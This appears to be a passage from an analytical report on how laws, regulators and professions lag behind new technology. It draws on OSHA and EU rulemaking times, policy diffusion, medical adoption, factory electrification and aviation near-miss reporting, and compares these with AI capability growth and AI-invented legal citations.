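Where a law does need people to follow one another's example, it matters whom it persuades first. Suppose everyone tends to conform, but some people like the new norm much more than others. A subsidy aimed at those who already like it will persuade many of them, but the remaining people are the most resistant and may not follow. Targeting the resistant instead will persuade fewer people directly, but each success makes the rest more likely to join. Richerson and colleagues call this trade-off poorly understood, so there is no general rule for whom to target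 first.

Governments can also choose to slow a technology instead of speeding up their institutions. Ottoman authorities limited the spread of the printing press because they feared it would weaken their power. According to Molho and colleagues, this also undermined the empire's ability to adopt later technologies. Slowing a technology gives institutions more time to adapt, but it may also deprive them of things that would have helped, including better ways for people to share information and coordinate.

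### Why rules change in bursts

Richerson and colleagues describe a simple model of collective choice in which some people propose a new rule and recruit supporters while others defend the existing one. The defenders have an advantage because people know the old rule's costs and benefits better and have already invested in living with it. The rule changes when supporters of the new one have the greater share of political power, which may require much more than a majority of the population.

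A rule can stay the same for years while opinion shifts steadily, and then change all at once. Suppose that 40% of people support a new rule and that support rises by one percentage point a year. If everyone has an equal vote, the supporters reach half after ten years. If each opponent has twice as much influence as each supporter, the supporters need two-thirds, which takes almost 27 years at the same pace.

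Richerson and colleagues cite gay marriage as a change that became possible rather suddenly, once both a majority of voters and the elite favoured it. By contrast, they say majority support has not been enough for climate policy, because the fossil fuel industry and its supporters can still block all but small steps.

A constant response rate describes this pattern badly over short periods. The institution in the model would show a response rate of zero over its first nine years and an extremely high one in the tenth. Rising support would better indicate how soon the rule might change, provided the observer also knew how much power each side had.

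## How long laws and regulations take

Even after a new rule has enough support, officials have to study the problem, write the text and take it through formal stages. Governments publish the dates of many of these stages, so the delays are easier to measure than the pace at which customs change.

### From first signal to enforcement

A typical safety rule goes through eight stages, although the details differ between countries.

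| Stage | What happens | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Accidents, research or a petition alert officials to a hazard | Nothing |
| Study | Staff estimate the risk and the cost of reducing it | Notice |
| Proposal | The government publishes a draft | Enough study to defend the draft |
| Negotiation | Legislators bargain, or an agency answers public comments | Usually a draft, though informal talks can start earlier |
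| Adoption | Legislators pass the law, or the agency issues the final rule | An agreed text |
| Technical standards | Experts specify tests and measurements | A fairly stable draft |
| Application | People have to start obeying the rule | Adoption, and often a grace period |
| Enforcement | Inspectors check, and courts hear disputes | Application, though hiring and training can start earlier |

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced most of these stages at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates more than 8 million American worksites. According to GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), OSHA's staff analyse a rule's costs and meet employers and workers while they study whether the rule is feasible. But they can't hold hearings on a proposal until they publish it, and opponents can't challenge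 a rule in court until it is final.

When stages overlap, shortening one may save no time. OSHA officials say that designing an industry survey and getting it approved takes at least a year, and that consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months. If the survey took a year, the two stages would take about 20 months one after the other but only 12 if an agency did them at the same time, in which case abolishing the panel would save no time.

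Technical standards can go out of date even when the law they were issued under still makes sense. In its first two years, OSHA adopted many existing standards from industry bodies and other federal rules. Industry bodies have since updated many of theirs, but most of OSHA's versions have stayed the same. An employer who follows the latest industry standard may therefore be breaking OSHA's rules. GAO reports that some employers may avoid updating their equipment for this reason, and that would delay safer practice.

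### Fifty-eight American workplace standards

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took an average of 93 months, or seven years and nine months, to issue each of its 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010. GAO counted from when OSHA first publicly signalled that it was working on a standard to when it published the final rule. On average, 54 of those months passed before OSHA published a proposal. The quickest standard took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

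In 1992, a federal court struck down the quickest standard, which covered more than 400 air contaminants at once, because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at the existing limit. Officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining many standards again.

The people GAO interviewed blamed the delays mainly on procedure, the courts and changing priorities. Congress and successive presidents have added requirements since 1980, including the small-business panels. Courts also require OSHA to support a standard with "substantial evidence", while most agencies only have to show that they did not act arbitrarily. OSHA must also show that a standard is feasible in each affected industry, which involves visiting worksites with the owners' permission.

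OSHA's priorities change partly because its head typically serves for only about three years. In the late 1990s, the agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to an ergonomics standard, instead of the usual five or so, and finished it a year after proposing it. Work on other standards had to wait, and Congress then cancelled the ergonomics standard.

These causes don't fully explain the delays. Revae Moran, who presented GAO's findings at a Senate hearing, said staff often put a standard aside and returned to it later without recording why. She could not say why a scaffold standard should take 19 years (Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, *Time Takes Its Toll*, 2012).

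The figures by decade don't show a steady slowdown either. Standards that OSHA finished in the 1980s took an average of 70 months, compared with 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. OSHA did finish fewer standards, with 24 in the 1980s, 23 in the 1990s and 10 in the 2000s. Its record therefore only partly supports Marchant's claim that agencies have become slower to react.

The nine standards for which Congress or the courts set a timetable took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. The timetables may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from some procedures. In one case, OSHA had already done much of the work when Congress gave it six months to finish.

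OSHA can act without a specific standard, since the law requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. It used this general duty against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. In the lag model, a general duty is a form of plasticity, because it can cover new cases without an amendment. But OSHA must show that the industry already recognises the hazard, which may be impossible when a new technology has only just created it.

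Employers sometimes adapt before the regulator does. After investigators linked diacetyl, a flavouring in microwave popcorn, to severe lung disease among factory workers, manufacturers improved ventilation, used less diacetyl or switched to other ingredients. OSHA had still not proposed a standard in 2012, six years after campaigners asked for an emergency one.

### How OSHA compares with other agencies

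An earlier GAO audit, *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), found that 16 rules at four other agencies took an average of just over four years, again measured from the start of work to the final rule.

| Agency | Average for four rules | Quickest and slowest |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Just over 1 year | 8 months and 22 months |
| Department of Transportation | Just over 3 years | 1.9 and 5.1 years |
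| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 5.5 years | 4.2 and 6.4 years |
| Food and Drug Administration | 7 years | 11 months and nearly 14 years |

OSHA's average is longer than all of these, though not much longer than the Food and Drug Administration's. But four rules per agency is a very small sample, and GAO warns that the rules aren't representative. Without its slowest rule, on drug labelling for doctors, the Food and Drug Administration's average would be under five years.

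OSHA looks more unusual in studies that cover more rules. *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that OSHA took an average of 12.5 years to complete an economically significant rule. The average for all agencies was about 2.5 years, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016). The libertarian Cato Institute generally takes a very different view of regulation, but its *What Regulatory Ossification* also singles out OSHA. It found a median of 13 months across the government and an average of about ten years at OSHA, though only four of the rules it counted were OSHA's. OSHA is therefore better treated as an extreme case than as a typical regulator.

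Some of the difference comes from the laws that agencies work under. The Mine Safety and Health Administration regulates a single industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know a lot about the hazards. The Clean Air Act names 187 hazardous pollutants that the EPA must control, and requires the agency to review the relevant standards at least every eight years. OSHA has no such schedule for revising its standards.

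Extra steps in rulemaking may add less time than they appear to. Public Citizen found that rules with an advance notice, a request for comments before the proposal, took 4.4 years on average, about twice as long as rules without one. But Legal Planet points out that agencies may issue these notices mainly for complicated or contentious rules, which would take longer anyway.

Writing time is only part of the lag, because a rule becomes more outdated until it is replaced. Suppose an agency takes 5.5 years to write each rule and issues a replacement every eight years. If each rule suits the conditions when work on it began, it is 5.5 years out of date when issued and 13.5 years out of date when replaced, an average lag of 9.5 years. Halving the writing time would reduce the average by 2.75 years, and replacing rules every four years would reduce it by two.

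### Ordinary legislation in the European Union

Under the European Union's ordinary legislative procedure, the European Commission proposes a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on the same text, in up to three rounds called readings. They often negotiate informally during the first reading.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024) reports that EU laws agreed at first reading in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term took 17 months on average, while those that needed a second reading took 39. Some subjects take longer. Clifford Chance's *How long is the EU legislative process* (2025) found that 46 financial services laws from roughly the same period took more than two years on average from proposal to publication, even though Parliament and the Council agreed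 on 44 of them at first reading.

At METR's central doubling time of 131 days, AI systems' time horizon on software tasks would double about four times in 17 months, growing 15-fold. In 39 months it would double about nine times, growing more than 500-fold. These figures don't include growth during the studies before the proposal or any grace period after adoption. Such growth matters much less for a law that doesn't depend on a particular level of capability.

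### Veto points

A *veto point* is a stage where one actor can stop or delay a change in the rules. A bill in the US Congress has to pass both the House and the Senate, usually after a committee in each has considered it, and the president can then veto it. US regulations have veto points too. OSHA sent its draft standard on silica dust to the White House budget office in February 2011. An executive order generally allowed 90 days for a review, but OSHA was still waiting 14 months later. This delay was probably not typical, since Moran told the Senate committee that she had heard few complaints about other reviews.

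Adding veto points can lengthen the time a law takes to pass. Suppose a law needs four actors to consent in the same year, and each has a 70% chance of agreeing in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all four agree is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the law takes 4.2 years to pass on average. If it needed only two actors, the average would be about two years. Real actors aren't independent, however. When one party controls several veto points, the actors at those points may all agree or all refuse together.

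The waits also vary greatly, even if a law's odds of passing are the same every year. With four actors, about a quarter of laws would pass in the first year, but 11% would still be waiting after eight years. In July 2026 the European Parliament approved a revision of air passengers' rights (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Council had held up the revision for more than a decade, so the average of 17 months would have been a very poor forecast for it.

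### Long stillness and sudden jumps

Budgets change in the same uneven way, and they are easier to study because governments set them every year in comparable units. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) compared spending changes in several Western democracies. Most changes were very small, but far more were huge than a bell curve would predict. Political scientists call this pattern *punctuated equilibrium*.

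The sizes of the changes followed a power law, in which large changes become rarer much more slowly than under a bell curve. On a bell curve, a change of at least two standard deviations happens about once in 22 years, and one of at least four about once in 16,000 years. On a power law with an illustrative exponent of two, doubling the size of the change makes it a quarter as frequent, so if the smaller change comes once in 22 years, the larger one comes once in 88.

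One explanation is that governments can attend to only a few issues at a time, and their procedures make it hard to act on any of them. Problems therefore build up until they force a large correction. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found support for this in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In all three, resistance to change increased at later stages of policymaking. Holding a debate takes less agreement than passing a law or moving money between budgets. Jones and his co-authors also found that countries' budget patterns varied with their formal institutions, so the design of a government affects how uneven its decisions are.

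Government policy can go generations without an abrupt change. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) identifies three periods of steady growth in American federal spending between 1791 and 2010, separated by breaks that came with wars or economic collapse.

Applying these results to law requires caution for two reasons. First, Workman and Thomas (2024) note a continuing debate over whether L-kurtosis, a common statistic for detecting punctuated change, captures what the theory describes. Second, a government has to pass a budget every year, while a statute stays in force until somebody changes it, so laws may go unchanged for even longer than budgets do.

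### Why an average delay misleads

Of the 58 OSHA standards, ten took less than three years and about a quarter took more than ten years. Only eight were within a year of the average time. The average is a reasonable summary of the agency's past work, but it is a poor predictor of how long the next standard will take.

An average delay also understates the average gap when capability grows exponentially. Suppose capability doubles every year, and an agency takes one year to finish one rule and seven to finish another. The average delay is four years, during which capability grows by a factor of 16. But capability grows by a factor of 2 during the first delay and 128 during the second, so the average factor is 65, and most of that comes from the slower rule.

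Counting only finished rules also understates how long rules take, because the slowest ones are still unfinished at the time of the count. GAO's 58 standards do not include the silica standard, which OSHA's staff worked on from 1997 until 2016. The same bias affects the European figures. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *The EU law-making process* (2024) gives an average of 13 months for laws agreed at first reading between July 2019 and December 2022. The average had risen to 15 months four and a half years into the parliamentary term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Co-decision procedure* (2024), and to 17 months by the end. It rose at least partly because the slow laws took longer to enter the count.

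### How laws spread between governments

Governments can save time by copying each other's policies. The American states are a good place to study this because they have similar powers and face many of the same problems. In 1969 the political scientist Jack Walker traced how 88 policies spread among them. Some states, such as New York and Massachusetts, tended to act early, while others followed leaders in their own region.

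Walker found that policies spread faster among states over time. Policies that first appeared between 1870 and 1899 took about 52 years on average to reach the last state to adopt them, while those that first appeared between 1930 and 1966 took about 26. Part of this drop must come from the study's end date, since a policy that began in 1940 had at most 26 years to spread by 1966.

Later researchers tested whether states influence one another. In 1990 Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry found that a state was more likely to introduce a lottery if its neighbours already had one. In 2006 Craig Volden found that states were more likely to copy children's health insurance policies from states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. These studies suggest that states copy their neighbours and policies that have worked elsewhere, much as individuals do in the models of biased transmission.

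The workmen's compensation laws that Ogburn studied spread unusually fast. If one of the 48 states had a law in 1911 and 42 had one by January 1922, the odds of a state having a law rose from 1:47 to 7:1. That requires a β of about 0.5 a year in the adoption equation. Copying may not explain all of the spread, because the states were all industrialising and some might have passed similar laws anyway.

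A government that adopts a law later can reuse the first government's draft, evidence and experience in court, which shortens the study and proposal stages. It still has to get the law through every stage at which its own system can block it. Germany's compensation scheme was available to copy for more than 25 years before any American state had a general compensation law in force.

A state that copies a three-year-old law starts three years behind, even if it passes the law immediately. Early adopters may have found faults in the law by then, so later adopters do better if they copy the corrections too.

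### Cars, aircraft and the choice of dates

Cars and aircraft appeared at about the same time, but the United States regulated their safety at very different speeds. Ford began making the Model T in 1908 and introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. In 1966, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which led to the first general federal safety standards for new cars. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903. In May 1926, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which required the government to license pilots and certify aircraft.

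| Starting point | Federal law | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First Model T, 1908 | 1966 car safety act | 58 years |
| Moving assembly line, 1913 | 1966 car safety act | 53 years |
| First powered flight, 1903 | 1926 Air Commerce Act | 22 years |
| First scheduled passenger airline, 1914 | 1926 Air Commerce Act | 12 years |

Aviation was easier to regulate than cars, partly because it had few operators and many of them wanted federal rules, since crashes frightened customers away. Car manufacturers attracted millions of customers without federal safety standards, and much of the effort to prevent accidents went into drivers and roads.

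States began regulating cars long before Congress regulated their design in 1966, 58 years after the Model T came out in 1908. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, and states later licensed drivers and built safer roads. By federal counts, deaths per mile driven fell by about three-quarters between 1921 and 1966, but people drove so much more that total deaths nearly quadrupled, to about 51,000 a year.

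The start date is uncertain even for a single regulation. OSHA's silica standard took 19 years counting from 1997, when staff began the work that led to it. It took 42 years counting from 1974, when the agency first considered a standard, according to Senator Tom Harkin at the 2012 hearing. GAO's list gives 4.2 years for the 1987 benzene standard because it counts from OSHA's renewed attempt in 1983 and leaves out the time spent on an earlier version, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1980.

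Tables circulating online list delays of "15 to 70 years" between various technologies and their regulation, often without sources. For the car alone, a compiler could get almost any figure in that range by choosing different inventions and laws. A delay figure is therefore useful only if it comes with the name of the rule and the dates of both the invention and the rule.

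## How long professions take to change their practice

Unlike a law, which takes effect on a known date, a change in how doctors treat heart attacks usually has no date, because thousands of people make it separately. Any figure for how long the change took depends on what share of doctors must have adopted it before it counts as complete.

New medical evidence normally reaches doctors in several steps. Researchers publish a trial, reviewers compare it with others, and textbook authors and guideline panels turn the results into advice. Medical schools then teach that advice to students, and doctors already in practice learn it from courses, journals and colleagues.

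Liability can slow a change in practice at first and speed it up later. In malpractice cases, courts commonly ask whether a doctor did what competent colleagues would have done. This test protects doctors who keep to an old treatment while few have switched to a new one, but puts them at legal risk once most have.

Retirement would eventually change a profession even if nobody learned anything after training. If careers last 40 years and members' ages are evenly spread, 2.5% of members retire each year. A practice that every newcomer learns would then reach half the profession in 20 years and 90% in 36.

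### The 17-year figure

Medical researchers often say that evidence takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure comes from Balas and Boren's *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000). *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), a National Academies report on American health care, cited them for a delay of about 15 to 20 years. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, counted 2,237 articles that had cited Balas and Boren by April 2025. They read the 135 most recent ones in English and found that 77 repeated the 17-year figure.

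Balas and Boren reached 17 years by adding the lengths of separate stages, which they took from different studies. One stage lasted 6 to 13 years, so the total ranges from 17 to 23 years.

Balas and Boren also estimated how quickly nine medical procedures came into use. For each one, they divided the percentage of patients receiving it by the number of years since a landmark trial. Use rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would take 15.6 years to go from zero to 50%. Evidence needed at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, so they attributed the remaining 9.3 years to getting it from there into practice, without measuring that step directly.

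The average also combines very different procedures. Repeating the calculation for each one, with the publication dates of the sources that Balas and Boren cite, gives results like these:

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Reported use | Points per year | Years to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
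| Diabetic eye examination | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |

The 15.6-year figure comes from averaging the yearly rates, which gives more weight to the procedures that were adopted quickly. Averaging the times for all nine procedures instead gives about 20 years.

The calculation assumes that use rises in a straight line, although most adoption curves are S-shaped. Six years after the landmark trial of a stool test for bowel cancer, 17% of eligible people were having the test. Use would reach 50% about 18 years after the trial if it rose in a straight line, but after about nine years if it followed an S-curve that started at 1%.

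Newer estimates look similar but measure different things. Khan and colleagues studied five cancer-control practices, including mammography and advice to quit smoking. *So what?*, a 2025 review of implementation science, reports that they found delays of 13 to 21 years between publication and implementation, with an average of 15. For acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, *Closing the Guideline Gap* (Reddy, Danford and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 16 years from the main trials to 90% uptake. This suggests faster change than Balas and Boren's 15.6 years, which measures the time to only 50% uptake. Other studies measure only the time until a guideline or journal article appears, before any patient has benefited.

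Thomson and colleagues also object that medicine has changed too much since 2000 for the old figure to apply. The cancer estimate weakens this argument but doesn't settle the matter. A practice that took 15 years to spread must have started at least 15 years ago, so such estimates can't show how quickly doctors will take up this year's discoveries.

Their second objection is that nobody has established the best speed for adopting new treatments. Low-risk treatments with strong evidence can spread quickly, but some delay leaves time to find mistakes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors rushed to use unproven drugs such as ivermectin. Doctors have also moved too quickly in ordinary times. For 25 years, they gave heart-attack patients preventive lidocaine without evidence that it worked. Yet experts took 13 years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs after trials had indicated that they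 worked.

These criticisms show that 17 years is a poor constant, but not that medicine changes quickly. A rise of 3.2 points a year is only a little faster than the 2.5 points that retirement alone would produce.

### Seven months for a steroid

Doctors can change much faster than that. On 16 June 2020, researchers running the British RECOVERY trial announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19. The same day, British guidelines recommended steroids for patients on oxygen. Närhi, Moonesinghe and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation of corticosteroids in treatment of COVID-19*, followed patients in 237 hospitals. The share of patients on oxygen who received a steroid rose from 27.5% in the week before the announcement to between 75% and 80% in January 2021. That is about 50 percentage points in seven months, more than 25 times Balas and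 Boren's average rate.

The drug had unusual advantages. Hospitals already stocked it, the instruction was short, and doctors were seeing large numbers of patients with the same disease. More than a quarter of patients were already receiving steroids, so adoption skipped the slow start of the S-curve. At the same rate of copying, raising use from 1% to 27.5% would have taken nearly another year.

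Even then, the odds of receiving a steroid were about half as high for patients over 80 as for those under 50, after adjusting for how ill they were. Withholding the steroid may have been right for some of the older patients.

*A learning health system approach to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that use of dexamethasone at 22 American hospitals jumped when the trial results appeared as a preprint, before peer review, and did not rise further when a journal published the reviewed article. The hospitals' treatment committee issued 45 versions of its guideline in a little over 14 months. In Australia, a national panel could update its advice within days of a major study, according to *Care for adults with COVID-19*.

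Reddy and colleagues want heart specialists to adopt such "living" guidelines, with AI searching for new evidence and people approving the changes. But the median delay between a major trial and its appearance in a guideline accounts for only two of the 16 years they cite for acute coronary syndrome. Updating guidelines instantly would not shorten the other 14 years unless it also made doctors more likely to follow the advice. Reddy and colleagues hope that prompts in patients' electronic records would do this.

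Most of the British doctors who changed their prescriptions in 2020 were already practising in 2019, so a profession can sometimes change without waiting for its older members to retire. However, Choudhry and colleagues' *Systematic review* (2005) linked more years in practice with lower quality of care, and in 15 of the studies it covered, longer-serving doctors followed standards for tests and screening less often. These comparisons can't easily separate the effects of age from the effects of training in an earlier decade.

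In research, the presence of senior people may delay change. The physicist Max Planck thought new scientific truths won because their opponents died. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published much more, often drawing on different earlier work. The outsiders' articles were also disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, who had apparently not used their control of money or journals to keep them out.

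Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier tests found little evidence that established scientists accept revolutionary theories more slowly than newcomers. Retirement may therefore matter because it makes room for other people, as well as removing those who refuse to learn.

### New motors on old shafts

A profession can also adopt a tool quickly and gain little from it for decades. The economist Paul David made this argument in 1990 about electricity in American factories. Manufacturers first used electric motors to drive machines in about 1883. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, motors still supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical drive in 1900.

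*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories powered their machines before electric motors. A steam engine or water wheel turned long iron or steel shafts under the factory ceiling, and leather belts connected these to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

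At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, two motors in the basement drove 1,700 looms through the old shafts. Owners then adopted "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines. They could arrange machines in the order of the work only with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Unit drive also let them build lighter, single-storey factories and stop one machine without stopping the others.

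Productivity gains from electrifying American factories came late. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to labour and capital for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power when this surge began, and its share rose to nearly 80% over the same decade.

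Owners waited because their old buildings still worked, and replacing them was unprofitable until power became cheaper and investment picked up. The surge also had causes other than electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

A law firm that lets its lawyers draft with AI but keeps its old way of checking drafts has done roughly what the Taftville mill did when it adopted a new source of power but kept its old layout. Unlike the mill, the firm can reorganize without paying for a new building, but somebody still has to design the new checking procedure and make colleagues follow it.

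### Invented citations in court

Law is the best-documented case of a profession dealing with a specific AI failure. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names and dates. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief in New York containing decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and a federal judge penalised them on 22 June 2023. The case is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin.

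The judge could apply an existing rule because federal procedure already made lawyers responsible for checking that the law supported their arguments. In the lag model, this duty had high plasticity, meaning that courts could apply it to new circumstances without rewriting it.

More specific rules followed at different speeds. Within weeks, and before the penalty in *Mata*, a federal judge in Texas had ordered lawyers in his court to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted text. The American Bar Association took about a year, issuing a formal opinion on generative AI in July 2024. One state court system took about three years. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), by June 2026 it was changing its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

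The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping in 2023 that publicity about the case would warn other lawyers off. By 25 May 2025, Charlotin had found 116 cases in 12 countries. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December, and the legal technology company Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 as of 10 October 2026. The total therefore doubled about every 2.7 months in the rest of 2025 and every 5.8 months in 2026.

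Figures for lawyers alone show a similar slowdown. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. The count rose about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025, but at the 2026 pace it would reach about 466 by the end of the year, a little more than twice the 2025 figure. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged invented citations in 7 decisions in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026, according to Law360 Canada (2026).

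None of this gives an error rate. The count in Charlotin's database could rise even if lawyers had become more careful, because lawyers are using AI more, opponents and judges are looking harder for invented cases, and the database has become better known. Still, a clear duty and well-publicised penalties did not stop the problem within three years. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that it has also persisted despite judges' orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

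Lawyers who buy a specialised tool still need to check its output. UNC Law Library cites research in which AI legal research tools that look up real documents still produced false information 17% to 33% of the time. A drafting tool saves a lawyer hours straight away, and a lawyer who skips the check faces no consequences until somebody notices.

Rules for lawyers also don't cover many of the people involved. According to Vaquill's figures, about three-fifths of the American decisions in the database involve no lawyer. A bar association can discipline its members, but it has no authority over someone who argues their own case with a chatbot.

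### Individual use and shared standards

Doctors, students and programmers have also started using AI much faster than their institutions have agreed on how to use it. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors using some kind of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, though much of that use was for paperwork. Surveys by Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute found that the share of students using generative AI for assessed work rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025.

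One diagnostic tool moved through medicine's formal stages of adoption fairly quickly. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. The American Diabetes Association accepted such systems as an alternative to ordinary screening in its 2020 standards, and American doctors could bill for them under a dedicated code from 2021. It helped that the tool did one well-defined job for which standards already existed.

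Hospitals have been slower to agree on how to check AI tools already in use. In June 2021, researchers reported that a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had missed two-thirds of cases at a Michigan hospital. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI, recommending that hospitals test and monitor their tools locally.

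Universities could ban ChatGPT within weeks of its release in November 2022, but a ban is hard to enforce on work done at home. Redesigning assessment takes longer. Since early 2025, the University of Sydney has allowed students to use AI by default, except in supervised assessments such as exams. This is closer to redesigning a factory around electric motors than to attaching a motor to the old drive shaft, because it changes which work the university relies on to show what a student can do. Each course still has to redesign its own assignments.

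Software projects are often limited by how much time people have to review code. An AI system can write a change in minutes, but an experienced programmer then has to decide whether it belongs in the project. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests, which suggests that the tests can't replace these reviewers. Some projects have responded with rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in April 2024, while others accept them if a named person takes responsibility.

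| Field | Starting date | Shared rule | Delay | Reach of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Penalty in *Mata*, June 2023 | Verification of citations, by June 2026 | About 3 years | One state's courts |
| Medicine | Sepsis study, June 2021 | Joint Commission guidance, September 2025 | 4 years 3 months | Hospitals that choose to follow it |
| Universities | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Sydney's assessment policy, early 2025 | Just over 2 years | One university |
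| Software | Preview of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, June 2021 | Gentoo's ban, April 2024 | Just under 3 years | One project |

These delays depend on the starting dates chosen, as with the first car laws, and the rules vary greatly in how binding they are, so the delays do not rank the fields. Even so, in two to four years each field produced only a local or voluntary rule, while individual use could rise by 30 percentage points in a single year.

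A doctor or student can start using AI on their own, but checking its output, disclosing its use and assessing work fairly mostly benefit other people, and how much anyone gains from these practices depends on how many others follow them. Licensing bodies in law and medicine can eventually make such practices compulsory. Programmers in most countries need no licence, so a rule about reviewing AI-written code has to spread from one employer or project to the next.

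## How institutions learn from failures, and what prevents it

Courts began to require checks on AI-drafted briefs after lawyers cited invented cases, and many older safety rules also began with a failure. A failure permanently changes a rule only if people complete five steps. Someone has to notice the failure and report it to others who can act. Investigators then have to explain it, officials or managers have to change the rule, and the institution has to retain the lesson after the people involved have left.

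| Step | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Backup systems hide the failure, or staff treat it as normal |
| Reporting | People conceal it because they fear blame or lawsuits |
| Explaining | There are few cases, and rival explanations suit different parties |
| Changing the rule | Opponents block the change, or investigators lack authority |
| Remembering | Staff leave and attention moves elsewhere |

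One weak step can limit learning even when the others work well. If 80% of failures get through each of the five steps, about 33% lead to a lasting change (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If staff report 20% of failures and the other steps stay at 80%, the share drops to 8%, and even perfect investigations would raise it only to 10%.

Each step in learning from a failure also has to lead to the next. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes hospital pharmacists who carefully recorded the prescribing errors they had caught by phoning junior doctors. The pharmacy did not share these records with the doctors or their trainers, who could have used the information to prevent further errors.

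### Near misses in aviation

Because crashes are rare, airlines also try to learn from near misses, events that did no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on about two-thirds of commercial flights, and very few of these errors lead to an accident.

People can easily mistake a near miss for a success. An article from Georgetown University describes an accident in which the pilots of a Boeing 737 made a steep, fast approach to a fairly short runway. The approach looked safe because similar ones had worked before. Official definitions can also keep near misses from being reported. Tamuz describes one over New York's La Guardia Airport that air traffic controllers did not report because it did not fit the formal definition of an operational error.

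A warning may also reach too few people. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976, about 16 months after the crash. Pilots, controllers and others can report anything they consider unsafe, except accidents and deliberate violations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but the space agency NASA manages it and removes the names of people and airlines from the reports. If a pilot reports a possible violation, the FAA can still take action but won't suspend the pilot's licence. Retired pilots and controllers look for patterns in the reports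 and warn the FAA.

Some of these reports have led to rule changes. After reports showed that even drinking coffee could dangerously distract crews, the FAA restricted non-essential activities in the cockpit. But the analysts can't change rules themselves. They noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, this information did not reach the right people at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

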